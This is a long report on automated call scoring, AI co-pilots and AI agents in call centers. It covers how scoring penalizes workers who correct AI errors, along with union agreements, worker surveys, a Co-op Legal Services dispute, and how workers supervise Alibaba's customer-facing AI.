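Automated call scoring software grades every call or chat for content, procedure or emotional tone. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes how it works, drawing on several thousand pages of Genesys documentation and material from other suppliers. The software records the call, and sometimes the worker's screen. It then transcribes the speech and searches the transcript for words and phrases the company has listed. For example, it can check whether the worker used the required greeting, or flag phrases the company dislikes, such as "calm down" and "I just work here".

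Sentiment analysis estimates how positive or negative a conversation was. In the Genesys product that Christl describes, words such as "perfect" and "thank you" may raise the score, while words such as "unacceptable" and "unfair" may lower it. In one sample report, the customer's words scored −30 and the worker's scored +27, so the call scored −3.

When a call's score combines the customer's side and the worker's, a customer who calls the refund rule unfair lowers it however well the worker responds. A worker who mostly takes complaints will look worse than one who mostly takes orders. The company can avoid this by scoring only the worker's side, but then a worker can raise the score just by saying "perfect" more often. Some suppliers also offer to rate friendliness or empathy from the tone of voice, though the law in some places limits software that infers workers' emotions.

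A language model can instead grade the transcript against a list of questions, much as the Genesys checklists do during a call. This allows for different wordings but still relies on an accurate transcript. If the scoring software uses the co-pilot's transcript of the kettle call, it has the wrong date too. The correct refund would then appear to have been granted a day late, while wrongly refusing it would appear to follow good procedure. The worker would lose points for making the kind of correction that a human check is meant to provide.

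A supervisor can catch this by listening to the recording. In the Genesys process, supervisors choose calls, listen to them, fill in an evaluation form and send the worker the result, which may include a numerical score. They can see the sentiment scores and highlighted passages as they evaluate the call, which may sway their judgment.

### What changes when software grades every call

Supervisors used to listen to a small sample of each worker's calls. If a worker takes 400 calls a month and a supervisor checks five, each call has a 1-in-80 chance of being reviewed, whereas software can grade all 400.

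When software grades all 400 calls instead of a sample of five, overriding the co-pilot becomes 80 times as risky if each low-scoring call has its own consequence, such as a warning or a compulsory coaching session. If the employer looks only at the average score, the expected loss stays the same. Suppose an override lowers a call's score by 20 points. In a sample of five, that call would lower the average by four points, but it has only a 1-in-80 chance of being in the sample, so the expected loss is 0.05 points. If the software grades all 400 calls, the same override lowers the average by 20 ÷ 400, which is also 0.05 points, but the worker loses this amount every time instead of occasionally losing four points.

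The larger change may be that often no one hears the worker's reasons for departing from the procedure. A supervisor who listens to five calls can hear those reasons, but listening to all 400 of a worker's calls, at six minutes each, would take 40 hours, a full working week. Most automated scores will therefore stand without anyone having heard the call, unless the worker objects or the company has a way to pick out doubtful scores.

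### From a score to coaching, pay or discipline

A low score can lead a supervisor to schedule coaching or training. Employers can also show workers their results during the day. One Genesys display that Christl describes has an arrow for each target, which points to a red zone when the worker is missing the target. Another ranks the members of a team and gives them points for keeping paperwork and holds short, transferring few calls to colleagues and taking breaks exactly on schedule. A worker who puts the kettle customer on hold to look for the courier's record, or transfers her to the delivery department, would earn fewer points.

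Workers may have a separate time limit for the paperwork after a call. By default, the timer in Genesys's call-center software turns yellow when half the time has passed and red at 90%. If the worker runs over, the software may alert a supervisor, though employers can let workers ask for more time. Workers with a co-pilot also need this time to correct its summary of the call.

NICE, which supplies the co-pilot described earlier, also sells software that calculates performance-based pay. A sample screen in its marketing shows a worker earning $1,000 based on handle time, keeping to the schedule, customer satisfaction and a quality score. Christl notes that it is unclear from the screen whether the sum is a bonus or the whole wage. On the kettle call, granting the refund would probably lengthen the handle time and might lower the quality score, but it would also please the customer. The effect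 on the worker's pay depends on how much weight the employer gives each measure.

Employers can reward or penalize workers through their schedules as well as their pay. Genesys's scheduling software lets employers give higher-ranked workers first choice of shifts and vacation days.

Christl found signs that many of these features were in use in Europe, but could not establish how employers actually used them.

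### When an optional prompt becomes compulsory

*AI and Job Quality*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes the clearest documented case, based on interviews with customer service workers in India. The workers' software suggested solutions to customers' problems. It also monitored the workers' speaking volume, speed and word choice, and prompted them to talk more quietly or slow down.

Some employers made it clear to workers that the co-pilot's prompts were suggestions. Others expected workers to follow them closely, except perhaps in extreme circumstances. Workers in both groups remembered prompts they had thought were wrong, but those who were free to use their own judgment felt more in control of the quality of their service.

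Some employers used the software's assessments only for coaching, so workers could take the advice that made sense and ignore the rest. Others fed the assessments directly into performance evaluations, which made the same prompts close to orders. Partnership on AI found that workers were often assessed on whether they complied with the software, which made their displays of empathy more uniform. However, this evidence comes from workers' own accounts, and nobody measured how often they followed a prompt they believed was wrong.

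Time targets are a less direct form of pressure. Dencik and colleagues interviewed 22 workers in Britain and 12 in Greece during 2022 and early 2023, at the telecommunications company BT and the outsourcing company Teleperformance. Grace, a BT worker (all names are pseudonyms), said that people tried to hurry calls along instead of doing what the customer needed. Paul, at Teleperformance in Greece, had to take the next call while still writing up the last one. Nick, at BT, said he could not hang up on a customer, but a call that ran a few minutes into a scheduled break lowered his score for keeping to the schedule.

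Grace also described an intelligent older colleague who tended to listen to the customer before starting on the case. This made him slower, and he was eventually "managed out". Grace added that he "wasn't ticking all the boxes", so his speed may not have been the only reason. Still, a worker has to listen first to notice that a delivery date is wrong.

None of these workers described accepting a mistaken AI suggestion to save time. It is reasonable to infer that the same pressure would lead workers to do so, but other evidence complicates this. Alibaba's workers used the AI slightly less when they had more chats open, and workers at the American software company left most suggestions unused even though their bonuses depended partly on speed.

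Following the software can also slow workers down. Rhys, at BT, knew nearly all the procedures by heart but had to follow scripts anyway, which lengthened calls that managers wanted to keep short. A time target alone would encourage a worker like Rhys to skip the script, but a score for following the procedure encourages following it.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some employers expect workers to follow AI prompts closely, and some assessments reward compliance | Indian workers' accounts to Partnership on AI | Documented in interviews |
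| Time targets make workers rush customers | British and Greek workers' accounts to Dencik and colleagues | Documented in interviews |
| Software can tie pay to handle time and a quality score | NICE's marketing, as described by Christl | Documented as a product feature |
| Time targets make workers pass on wrong AI suggestions | The pressure that workers describe | Inference |
| Scoring software marks down correct overrides when it shares the co-pilot's transcript | How the products work | Inference |

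### Whether workers blame the software or their managers

The workers who spoke to Dencik and colleagues tended to blame management and the company more than the software. The researchers call this "seeing through" the technology. Eleni, at Teleperformance in Greece, said the pressure came from the supervisor, not a computer.

Their examples show how the same measurement can be harmless in one team and threatening in another. Rhys said a bored manager might suddenly start monitoring a particular statistic. Joe, who had worked as a BT supervisor, said the pressure depended on whatever was worrying the directors that month. Sian knew someone senior in human resources who admitted that managers who "had it in" for a worker would find something on the system to use against them. In a team like that, a worker who often overrides the co-pilot gives a hostile manager more to use against them, even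 if each override is correct.

Partnership on AI reached a similar conclusion from the Indian interviews. It argues that executives' decisions about how much judgment workers may use and how hard to push targets probably affect workers more than their immediate managers' choices do. If so, a company can remove much of the penalty for disagreeing with a co-pilot without replacing any software.

The interviews are weaker evidence about how much the software is to blame. Dencik and colleagues found participants partly through union contacts and personal connections, and many of those at BT belonged to the union. Workers who deal with a supervisor every day may also notice that supervisor's choices more easily than those of the software's designers. Christl argues that the design matters, because suppliers' default settings and recommendations can influence what employers do. Luca, a Teleperformance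 worker in Greece, felt that the job was to "please the system" rather than help the caller.

### British workers' experience of sentiment scores

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers at several British call centers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives at eight. In telecommunications and finance, 81.3% of the workers surveyed were under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis. This figure does not show how many workers' pay depended on a sentiment score.

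In the interviews, union representatives said that sentiment-related measures could affect the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. For someone with a monthly bonus of £200, that would be as much as £80. Spread over 400 calls, that averages 20 pence a call, but many bonuses have a cut-off, and a worker just above it could lose far more than 20 pence because of one badly scored call.

Some workers said that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Suppliers and managers usually told them that the software analyzed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it also judged tone and might disadvantage neurodivergent workers or people with certain accents. Pannini and Benassi did not test these suspicions. The suspicion about accents is plausible where scores rely on a transcript, since speech recognition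 makes many more errors with some accents than with others, but more errors do not necessarily lower a score.

Secret or unclear scoring criteria can discourage workers from overriding the co-pilot, even if the software never penalizes overrides. A worker who loses points and cannot find out why may suspect it was because they ignored the co-pilot on one call, so following its suggestions becomes the safer choice.

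At some of the call centers, workers could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while at others this was difficult. Pannini and Benassi found that workers seemed to feel less negative about sentiment analysis where they could more easily challenge a score and have a manager correct it. This does not show that the corrected scores were more accurate. Employers that offer reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways, which would improve workers' opinions of the software.

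The finding still makes sense, because a review gives a worker who was right to override the co-pilot a chance to recover the lost points. Many managers had a limited understanding of the algorithms, which makes it hard for them to explain a score, but they may not need that understanding to correct one. A manager who listens to the kettle call can hear the customer say "thirtieth" without knowing how the software works.

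Worker representatives often had no say in these arrangements until after the employer had decided to adopt the AI, although unions elsewhere have negotiated limits on monitoring.

### The dispute at Co-op Legal Services

Co-op Legal Services is a British firm that advises the public on wills, probate and estates. In October 2026, the *Guardian* reported that the firm was using an OpenAI system to record and analyze staff's calls with customers and give them a percentage score. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the system assessed more than 50 aspects of each call and gave managers pass and fail results, which they used to analyze employees' performance.

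Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026) describes an AI call-monitoring system that a firm had introduced within the previous couple of months. It covered dozens of staff, and some of their callers had recently lost a relative. A whistleblower called the system "oppressive and dystopian". One anonymous employee contrasted the AI, which monitored every word, with the old practice of occasionally listening to calls to check compliance. Managers also used the data to look for ways to increase sales.

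The firm rejected the criticism. Caoilionn Hurley, the managing director of Co-op Life Services, said that AI allowed the firm to review every conversation, keep standards consistently high and give staff better-informed coaching, while human judgment and accountability remained central. The firm also said that the reviews helped it meet its obligations to the solicitors' regulator. Rose adds that the firm had received no formal complaints or grievances about the system, and that a recent staff survey contained no negative comments about it.

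Co-op described the AI as a support tool that did not make decisions. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union objected that "unaccountable computer systems should not be people's managers", as *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports.

Even if the firm's description is accurate, the employee could have good reason to worry, because a manager may make every formal decision about a worker while relying heavily on the AI's results. It matters more whether managers listen to a failed call before they act on the result, and whether a fail can affect pay or promotion, but neither is clear from the news coverage.

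The lack of grievances is weak evidence that staff were content, because the system was only about two months old and a formal complaint would have identified the worker who made it. Anonymous criticism from one or two people does not show how many of their colleagues agreed.

The sales purpose deserves more attention than it received. A worker who spares a grieving caller a sales pitch out of consideration would lose points if mentioning another product is among the 50 or so aspects scored, but not otherwise.

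### When it pays a worker to override

A simple rule brings these pressures together. A worker who cares only about their own gains and losses will override a suggestion when:

*pL* > *T* + *qD*

Here *p* is the worker's estimate of the chance that the suggestion is wrong, and *L* is what the worker personally loses by following a wrong one. *T* is what the worker loses from the extra time an override takes. *q* is the chance that overriding brings a penalty, and *D* is the size of that penalty. The rule assumes that an override fixes any error.

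Suppose the kettle worker thinks there is a 30% chance that the co-pilot has the date wrong, and that passing on an error would cost the worker 50 pence on average in lost bonus. The expected loss from following the suggestion is 0.3 × 50, or 15 pence. Taking an extra minute to check the date costs the worker 8 pence, and a 10% chance of a 100-pence penalty for overriding adds another 10 pence. Overriding therefore has an expected cost of 18 pence, which is more than the 15 pence it would save, so the worker refuses the refund. Without the penalty, overriding would cost only 8 pence, and the worker would check the date.

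These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time separates the effects of an employer's different choices.

| Situation | Expected loss from following (*pL*) | Cost of overriding (*T* + *qD*) | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in place | 15 pence | 8 + 10 = 18 pence | Follows |
| No penalty | 15 pence | 8 pence | Overrides |
| No penalty, but time costs twice as much | 15 pence | 16 pence | Follows |
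| Penalty in place, but errors cost the worker twice as much | 30 pence | 8 + 10 = 18 pence | Overrides |

With the penalty, the worker overrides only if the chance of an error is above 36% (18 ÷ 50), compared with 16% without it. The penalty therefore changes the worker's decision when they have a moderate suspicion, between 16% and 36%, which is when a quick check would be most useful.

Removing the penalty would not make workers check everything. If a co-pilot is right 98% of the time and nothing about a particular suggestion seems odd, the expected loss from following it is 2% of 50 pence, or one penny, which is less than the cost of the time needed to check it. A company that wants workers to check such suggestions has to give them time to do so or make checking much quicker.

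The worker may also lose almost nothing from an error. The record of the kettle call shows a late request and a correct refusal, so the shop will probably never trace the mistake to the worker. If the kettle cost £30, a 30% chance of wrongly refusing the refund costs the customer an expected £9, but the worker may refuse because overriding would cost them 18 pence.

Many workers care about customers, and those who would feel bad about cheating one have a larger *L* than the bonus scheme alone would give them. An employer can also raise *L* by penalizing workers who pass on AI errors. This would encourage overrides but also punish workers for the software's mistakes, including ones they had no way to notice.

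### When the worker pays only for being wrong

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model of a related problem, in which a person chooses between a safe and a risky action after an algorithm recommends one. The person and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. The algorithm's designer and the person want the same outcome, except that the person suffers an extra loss if they go against the recommendation and turn out to be wrong.

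On the kettle call, refusing the refund is the safe action and granting it is the risky one. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly refusing, *b* the cost of wrongly granting, and *x* the worker's extra loss for wrongly granting a refund against the co-pilot's advice. The worker grants the refund only if the chance that the shop does not owe it is no higher than:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *x*)

Suppose either mistake costs £30. With no extra loss, the limit is 30 ÷ 60, so the worker grants the refund if they are at least 50% sure the customer is entitled to it. If the extra loss is also £30, the limit falls to 30 ÷ 90, and the worker has to be about 67% sure. A worker who is 60% sure will refuse, although the shop would be better off granting the refund.

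McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger extra loss never makes people less likely to follow the recommendation and never improves the outcome for the designer. As the loss grows, the person's own information, such as how the customer sounded, has less effect on the decision. In some situations, every way of making recommendations is worse than making none.

In their model, an override brings the extra loss only if it turns out to be a mistake. This resembles an employer that investigates after something goes wrong and is harsher on workers who ignored the software. A person who is certain the recommendation is wrong expects no extra loss from overriding it, and so will override it however large that loss is.

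The penalty *D* in the earlier rule can fall on any override, right or wrong, as when software deducts points whenever a worker leaves out the suggested wording. If every override drew the 100-pence penalty, overriding would cost the worker 108 pence, while following a suggestion they knew to be wrong would cost 50. Such a penalty can therefore deter workers even from corrections they are sure about.

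Workers may still be somewhat reluctant to disagree with the co-pilot even without formal penalties, such as a lost bonus. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as the normal one, a mistake made by departing from it may feel worse than the same mistake made by following it.

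One remedy they propose is for the algorithm to withhold its recommendation when it is least certain. This gives up some information but leaves people freer to use their own. The kettle co-pilot could display the 30-day rule and ask the worker to confirm the delivery date, without telling them to refuse. But the proposal comes from a mathematical model, which cannot predict how large the benefit would be in a call center. The remedy also works only if withholding the recommendation favors neither decision. If the scoring software still rewards a refusal and a voucher, the worker has the same reason as before to refuse the refund.

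### The case for scoring every call

Small samples are also unfair to workers. Suppose 80% of a worker's calls meet the company's standard. If a supervisor checks five at random, there is about a 26% chance that three or fewer will pass, which would make a good worker look mediocre. If all 400 calls are scored, the result will usually be within four percentage points of 80%, and the worker doesn't have to worry that the supervisor happened to pick an unusually bad call.

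Software also applies the same criteria to everyone, while supervisors may disagree about what counts as a polite call or have favorites. But grading more calls by fixed criteria reduces only some kinds of error. If the software misjudges a worker's accent in the same way on every call, grading all 400 will produce a precise score that is still wrong.

Data from a wide range of calls may be most useful for coaching. Pannini and Benassi note that having so much data makes it easier to identify recurring problems and the training workers need. The Indian workers who spoke to Partnership on AI appreciated real-time coaching when their employers did not use it to evaluate or punish them. Some also complained that the software criticized them without suggesting how to improve.

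Scoring could even make it easier to disagree with a co-pilot, if the company graded the result of the call instead of whether the worker used the suggested procedure. The company would need independent evidence of the right result, at least for a sample of the calls in which workers didn't follow the co-pilot's advice. In the kettle call, a reviewer who compared the courier's record with the transcript would discover that the software had misheard the date, mark the refund as correct and restore the worker's points.

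## How managers and unions can protect workers' judgment

A manager who chooses to grade the kettle refund by its result can reverse that decision a month later. Workers have firmer protection when the employer has to negotiate before changing the rules. Unions negotiate collective agreements, which are binding contracts with the employer. In Germany, employees also elect works councils, which negotiate separate "works agreements" on matters such as new technology. Many of the resulting clauses affect whether a worker can safely disagree with a co-pilot, though few mention co-pilots.

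### Why similar software leaves workers different amounts of discretion

British union representatives said that software that estimates workers' emotions could affect their pay. But at Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, works agreements prohibit using speech analytics to monitor employees' emotions, according to Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025), in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, so a worker there can skip a cheerful suggested line without worrying about a sentiment score.

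*Contested Automation* (2026), an article on job quality in call centers, examines how unions contest the harm that algorithms and AI can do. It combines labor process theory with power resources theory, which explains workers' gains by their sources of power, such as legal rights, a large union membership or skills that are hard to replace. Its subtitle includes the term "double indeterminacy", which the sociologist Chris Smith introduced to labor process theory in 2006 to describe employers' uncertainty about both how much effort a worker will make and whether they will stay.

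AI affects both uncertainties employers face: how hard workers will work and whether they will quit. Automated scoring gives managers more control over effort, though workers who resent it may quit. A co-pilot can also make quitting less costly for the employer by helping newcomers learn the job faster, as it did at the American software company. If experienced workers are easier to replace, they gain less bargaining power from threatening to leave and depend more on collective rights.

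*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compared two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. Worker representatives in both countries acted to protect workers' privacy and discretion, but they relied on different sources of power. German works councils have a legal right to share in decisions about technology that can monitor performance or behavior. The Norwegian union complained to the data protection agency about video monitoring in call centers, and the agency found that the monitoring violated employees' privacy. Management and the unions then returned to more cooperative negotiations, and a joint taskforce put limits on using an AI speech analytics tool to identify individuals' performance.

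### What American workers reported

Managers' choices also matter among workers represented by the same union. For *Making Call Center Jobs Better*, Doellgast and O'Brady (2020) surveyed 2,100 call center workers represented by the Communications Workers of America (CWA). In the two least stressful companies, about a third of workers reported very high stress, compared with over 60% in most of the others. Workers at the least stressful company described better training and less emphasis on discipline, while those at the most stressful had little discretion and feared that their jobs would move abroad. Stress also varied between groups of workers at the same company.

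The survey took place in December 2017, before generative AI, and none of its questions were about co-pilots. But several correspond to the four conditions of real oversight.

| Condition | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Can notice an error | 52% said the information in their systems was inadequate |
| Has time to act | Over 70% said there was not enough time between calls |
| Has authority to choose otherwise | 34% had little or no discretion over decisions such as adjusting a price or issuing a credit |
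| Is not penalized | 70% felt that monitoring data served mainly to discipline them |

A quarter of the workers had to follow company scripts word for word, and another 39% could change them only slightly. Among workers with high personal stress, 70% had one of these two restrictions, compared with 47% of those with low stress. Workers with bonuses based on individual performance reported more stress than those with team bonuses.

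These associations do not prove that giving workers more discretion would reduce their stress. A company that trusts its staff may also train them better, and a stressed worker may judge the same rules more harshly. The union emailed the survey, and only about 5% of its members at the eight main employers responded. People with strong complaints may have been more likely to answer.

The answers also show that belonging to a union does not guarantee any of the four conditions. CWA has long negotiated limits on using monitoring for discipline, yet most of these workers thought monitoring was mainly for discipline. Some may have had weaker contracts, and others managers who found ways around the rules.

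By 2023, AI tools allowed more intensive monitoring and coaching tailored to each worker, according to *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, 2023). That year, CWA and researchers from Cornell and McMaster universities surveyed nearly 3,000 of the union's call center members. Most said that automated feedback tools made their work more stressful, and similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer or improve customer service. But tools for training and for finding product and customer information were associated with higher job satisfaction.

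Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, reported these results to the US Senate in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, while also arguing for stronger bargaining rights. The results are still useful because they separate the search tool from the prompts about tone, which a single co-pilot may combine. A company could keep the search tool and turn off the prompts.

### Notice and consultation

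Deutsche Telekom's management has to consult the works council before it buys new technology. A joint committee then assesses the risk to employees and decides whether formal negotiations are needed. One important question is whether the software can record or track data about individuals.

Consultation mainly helps with the first condition, the ability to notice an error. If a works council asked where the kettle co-pilot gets its delivery dates, it would learn that they come from the transcript. It could then ask the company to connect the courier's records, or at least to label the date as something the customer said. Workers who first see the co-pilot on launch day would have to discover the problem during calls.

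IBM Germany's 2020 agreement sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits automated decisions that immediately affect employees if no human oversees them, and permits low-risk uses, such as a training recommendation that only the employee and their direct supervisor can see. Uses in between, such as career planning, may need more oversight or negotiation. Works councilors at IBM and Deutsche Telekom thought their agreements had improved health and safety and made employees more positive about the AI the companies adopted, though works councils had helped negotiate those agreements.

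Consulting workers is of limited use if they do not understand the software. In one of the case studies that Doellgast and colleagues collected, the works council at a German logistics company prevented management from using new software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. But workers had no continuing role in how the company introduced the system, partly because management knew much more about it.

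Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas faced a similar problem. They had always chosen the order in which they cleaned their rooms, until one employer introduced an app that chose for them. Their union, the Culinary Union, had already won the right to bargain over new technology mid-contract, so it requested the app's records. A member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of cases in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The housekeepers also mapped the inefficient zigzag routes the app had given them and showed the maps to its developers. The resulting agreement restored their discretion over the work. Call center workers could do the same with a co-pilot by recording its wrong suggestions and comparing them with the company's own data.

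CWA contracts also include a different kind of notice, given to workers before a monitoring session begins. This made sense when supervisors listened to a handful of calls. If software grades all 400 of a worker's calls in a month, the notice applies to every call and the worker learns nothing useful from it. The limits on how the employer may use the results then matter more.

### Limits on discipline

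CWA contracts require employers to use monitoring for coaching and development instead of discipline. The union has also negotiated agreements at major telecommunications and airline companies that restrict discipline for missing time-based targets, such as average handle time. These clauses address the fourth condition, that workers are not penalized for overriding the AI. They become more valuable as chatbots take over simple calls, because the remaining calls tend to take longer.

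Employers do not always accept such limits. CWA members at AT&T "lived in constant fear that their calls were being secretly monitored" before they won their monitoring clause, according to CWA's *AT&T "Legacy T" Bargaining Report #28*. The report describes a later negotiation in which the company wanted to resume secretly monitoring some calls and to discipline workers over the results. This is the union's account, but it shows that a protection can come up for negotiation again when a contract expires.

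Workers can also face discipline for following the software's prompts. Salaam reports that the prompts often recommend wrong solutions that may violate company policy. A ban on using call data for discipline would protect workers whether they follow the prompts or ignore them.

In the earlier example, removing the penalty for overriding was enough to make the worker check the delivery date. But the clause might also cut the worker's loss for passing on an error from 50 pence to 20. A 30% chance of an error would then cost them 6 pence on average, less than the 8 pence of time that checking takes, so they would have no financial reason to check even though they were free to disagree.

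Guaranteed time can make checking worthwhile again, for example if the worker loses only 3 pence by spending the extra minute. Some CWA contracts help with the second condition by guaranteeing time between calls for paperwork and complex customer issues. Workers can use that time to correct a co-pilot's summary, but they can look up a courier's record during the call only if their handle-time target allows it.

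### Keyword searches and group-level data

The labor researcher Sean O'Brady told Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, that one union agreement forbids managers from using keyword searches to track calls. Under such a ban, a manager cannot search hundreds of transcripts for workers who omitted "voucher" or used a discouraged phrase. This removes one way of penalizing workers for overriding the co-pilot, mainly on wording. But a language model can look for calls in which the worker ignored the suggested remedy without searching for specific words. A clause that mentions only keywords may not cover this, so unions would do better to restrict the purpose of a search as well as the method.

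A broader protection is to keep individual results from managers. Deutsche Telekom's agreements allow it to gather performance data only for groups of at least five employees. Workers can see their own results and choose whether to share them with their team leader, who may not ask for them. The agreements also regulate when team leaders may listen to calls and for how long. In Italy, a 2022 agreement between unions and the telecommunications companies TIM and Wind prohibits the companies from monitoring individual performance with the software that matches customers to call center workers.

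Suppose five workers are scored as a group, and each takes 400 calls. If one of them loses 20 points on one call by correctly overriding the co-pilot, the group's average falls by 0.01 points, and the manager cannot tell whose call caused the drop. The worker is therefore much less likely to be penalized, although colleagues who share a bonus may still complain about someone who takes longer on calls.

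Managers can still learn a good deal about the software from group data. If a group rejects a third of the co-pilot's refund suggestions, the company has a reason to examine those suggestions. However, group data does not identify a worker who keeps giving customers bad advice. Managers can still listen to calls within the agreed limits, but they will find such a worker more slowly.

### Contesting a score

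IBM Germany has an AI Ethics Council of AI experts and representatives of the employer and employees. It discusses employees' complaints about AI tools, reviews AI recommendations and corrects them if necessary. A 2021 agreement covering Spanish banks gives workers the right to request human intervention and the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated variables.

A review can help meet the fourth condition after the fact, and it seemed to ease British workers' distrust of sentiment scores. But the reviewer has to listen to the recording, since the transcript may contain the disputed error. The worker also needs access to the recording, and their bonus has to reflect any correction.

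American union members rarely report having the right to see such data. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,634 union members from all sectors in early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Advance notice was the most common provision, and access to the data was the least common. Nearly half did not know their contract well enough to say whether it had one.

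Workers without a union rarely have a contract of this kind, and Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of American workers have no union representation. If Hertel-Fernandez's figure holds for union members generally, only about 4% of American workers know of a contract provision that covers these tools.

Even workers who know their rights may hesitate to use them. O'Brady told Isaacs that formal grievances had decreased in some remote jobs because workers feared losing permission to work from home. Remote workers also see less of their colleagues and union representatives, so a worker who loses points for the same reason as a colleague may never learn that the other did too. A low number of complaints about AI scores is therefore poor evidence that the scores are accurate.

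### How full transcripts weaken protection against dismissal

Union contracts commonly require an employer to have "just cause" for firing someone. If the union disputes a dismissal, an independent arbitrator may decide whether the employer's reason was good enough.

O'Brady describes how managers and unions used to argue over a bad call. The manager would suggest that the worker was not qualified, and the union might answer that the training was poor or the worker had had a bad week, and that their statistics for the past year were good. Now a manager who wants to get rid of someone, perhaps because they complained about conditions or took a lot of leave, can go through AI-generated transcripts and find every mistake. Even top performers make mistakes, but arbitrators who look at this evidence often do not see that the employer targeted the worker.

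Software that checks every call can give a manager who wants a pretext to discipline a worker many more errors to cite. Suppose a good worker makes an error on 2% of calls and takes 400 calls a month. A supervisor who checks five calls a month will find about one error in a year, while software that reads every transcript could find 96, even though the worker's performance hasn't changed.

Overrides that depart from procedure could also end up in such a file, even if nobody objected at the time. That gives workers another reason to go along with the co-pilot.

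An arbitrator could put the 96 errors in context by asking for the same search of several colleagues' transcripts. If those colleagues average 100 errors each, the file shows only that the worker was singled out. The union would need access to the data to make this argument. Complete records can also help a worker, for instance by proving that an override was correct or that bad advice came from the co-pilot. O'Brady's account is a researcher's summary of what unions face, and it does not establish how many dismissals have happened this way.

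### The employer's case for limiting discretion

Discretion can harm customers as well as help them. A worker who can decide on refunds may be more generous to charming or persistent callers, so two people with the same faulty kettle could get different answers. Workers may also leave out a legally required warning because it is awkward to say. If they can skip an identity check, someone with a convincing story may get into another person's account. Employers have good reason to make these warnings and identity checks mandatory and to confirm that workers carry them out.

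Employers also have legitimate uses for data on individual workers. The US Chamber of Commerce argues that AI can provide insights into workers' performance and allow more targeted coaching, as Portside's *'Constantly Monitored'* reports. An employer that sees only group averages cannot easily tell who needs extra training. The chamber's technology policy director, Michael Richards, also acknowledged "legitimate concerns" about the technology and said employers recognize the importance of discussing it with their staff.

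Consistency is a good reason for a common refund rule, but applying the rule consistently requires letting workers correct the co-pilot's facts. If a shop gives every customer 30 days from delivery to request a refund, a customer whose delivery date the software misheard could get less time than everyone else unless a worker can correct it. Identity checks are different because they are meant to stop callers from talking workers into exceptions. For these checks, the employer could require a second person to approve any override.

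Clauses on notice, discipline and group data do little to settle who may grant the refund. A worker with all of these protections may still need a supervisor's permission, so management usually decides whether workers have authority, the third condition. In a case like the kettle, the employer can meet this condition at little cost by letting workers approve refunds up to a set amount if they record the courier's date.

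Employers also need workers to report the co-pilot's mistakes. O'Brady argues that managers will not hear about problems with the technology in workplaces that lack protections and have a culture of fear, while a union can collect workers' complaints and pass them on. If a worker who corrects a delivery date for one customer can also tell a manager that the software confuses "thirtieth" with "thirteenth", the company can fix the error for every customer.

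## When the AI talks to the customer and the worker supervises

With a co-pilot, the worker on the kettle call can ask the customer to repeat the delivery date, but if an AI conducts the conversation, the worker may not be listening when the customer gives it. The AI asks the customer what went wrong, works out that the refund period has ended and offers a voucher, while the worker monitors several conversations at once. The worker no longer chooses the wording, the sequence or the first diagnosis, and mainly decides when to step in.

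Stepping in can be harder than answering the call from the start, because the worker has to deal with any promises the AI made or annoyance it caused. The worker may also be responsible for the conversations they leave alone.

### How a takeover works

Alibaba, which had earlier given its Taobao workers an AI that suggested replies, developed one in May 2024 that talks to customers itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, describe how workers supervise it:

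1. A simple chatbot tries to solve the customer's problem. If it fails, software sorts the chat. Standard problems go to the AI, with one worker responsible for each chat, and the rest go straight to a worker.
2. The AI infers the problem from the order and earlier messages, asks follow-up questions and proposes a solution from Alibaba's standard procedures.
3. Two programs monitor the chat. One looks for wording that suggests frustration, and the other checks whether the customer now wants something the AI cannot handle.
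4. If either program detects a high risk of failure, the software transfers the chat to the worker. The worker can also watch the chat and take over without an alert.
5. The worker finishes the chat.

In one sample chat, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest of the money.

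That customer kept asking where the money was, but a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer is unlikely to trigger an alert, because neither monitoring program checks whether the AI's answers are true. If the AI wrongly tells the kettle customer that her refund period ended yesterday, and she believes it, the worker will catch the mistake only if they happen to read that chat and check the date.

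Other suppliers use more signals. Sharma (2026), in *Human in the Loop, Not Out of the Loop*, describes a traffic-light display from the software company Exotel. Orange may mean the customer's mood is getting worse or the AI has low confidence in its latest answer. Red may mean the customer is clearly frustrated or has asked for a person. Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* describes a tool that warns supervisors about payment disputes and possible rule violations, and lets the AI request help from a supervisor.

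Companies can also write their own rules. In one of Exotel's examples, a rule alerts a person when the AI proposes a refund above a certain amount. This protects the company from paying too much, but not a customer whose refund the AI wrongly refuses. To catch the kettle error, the company would also need an alert for refusals, at least those within a few days of the deadline.

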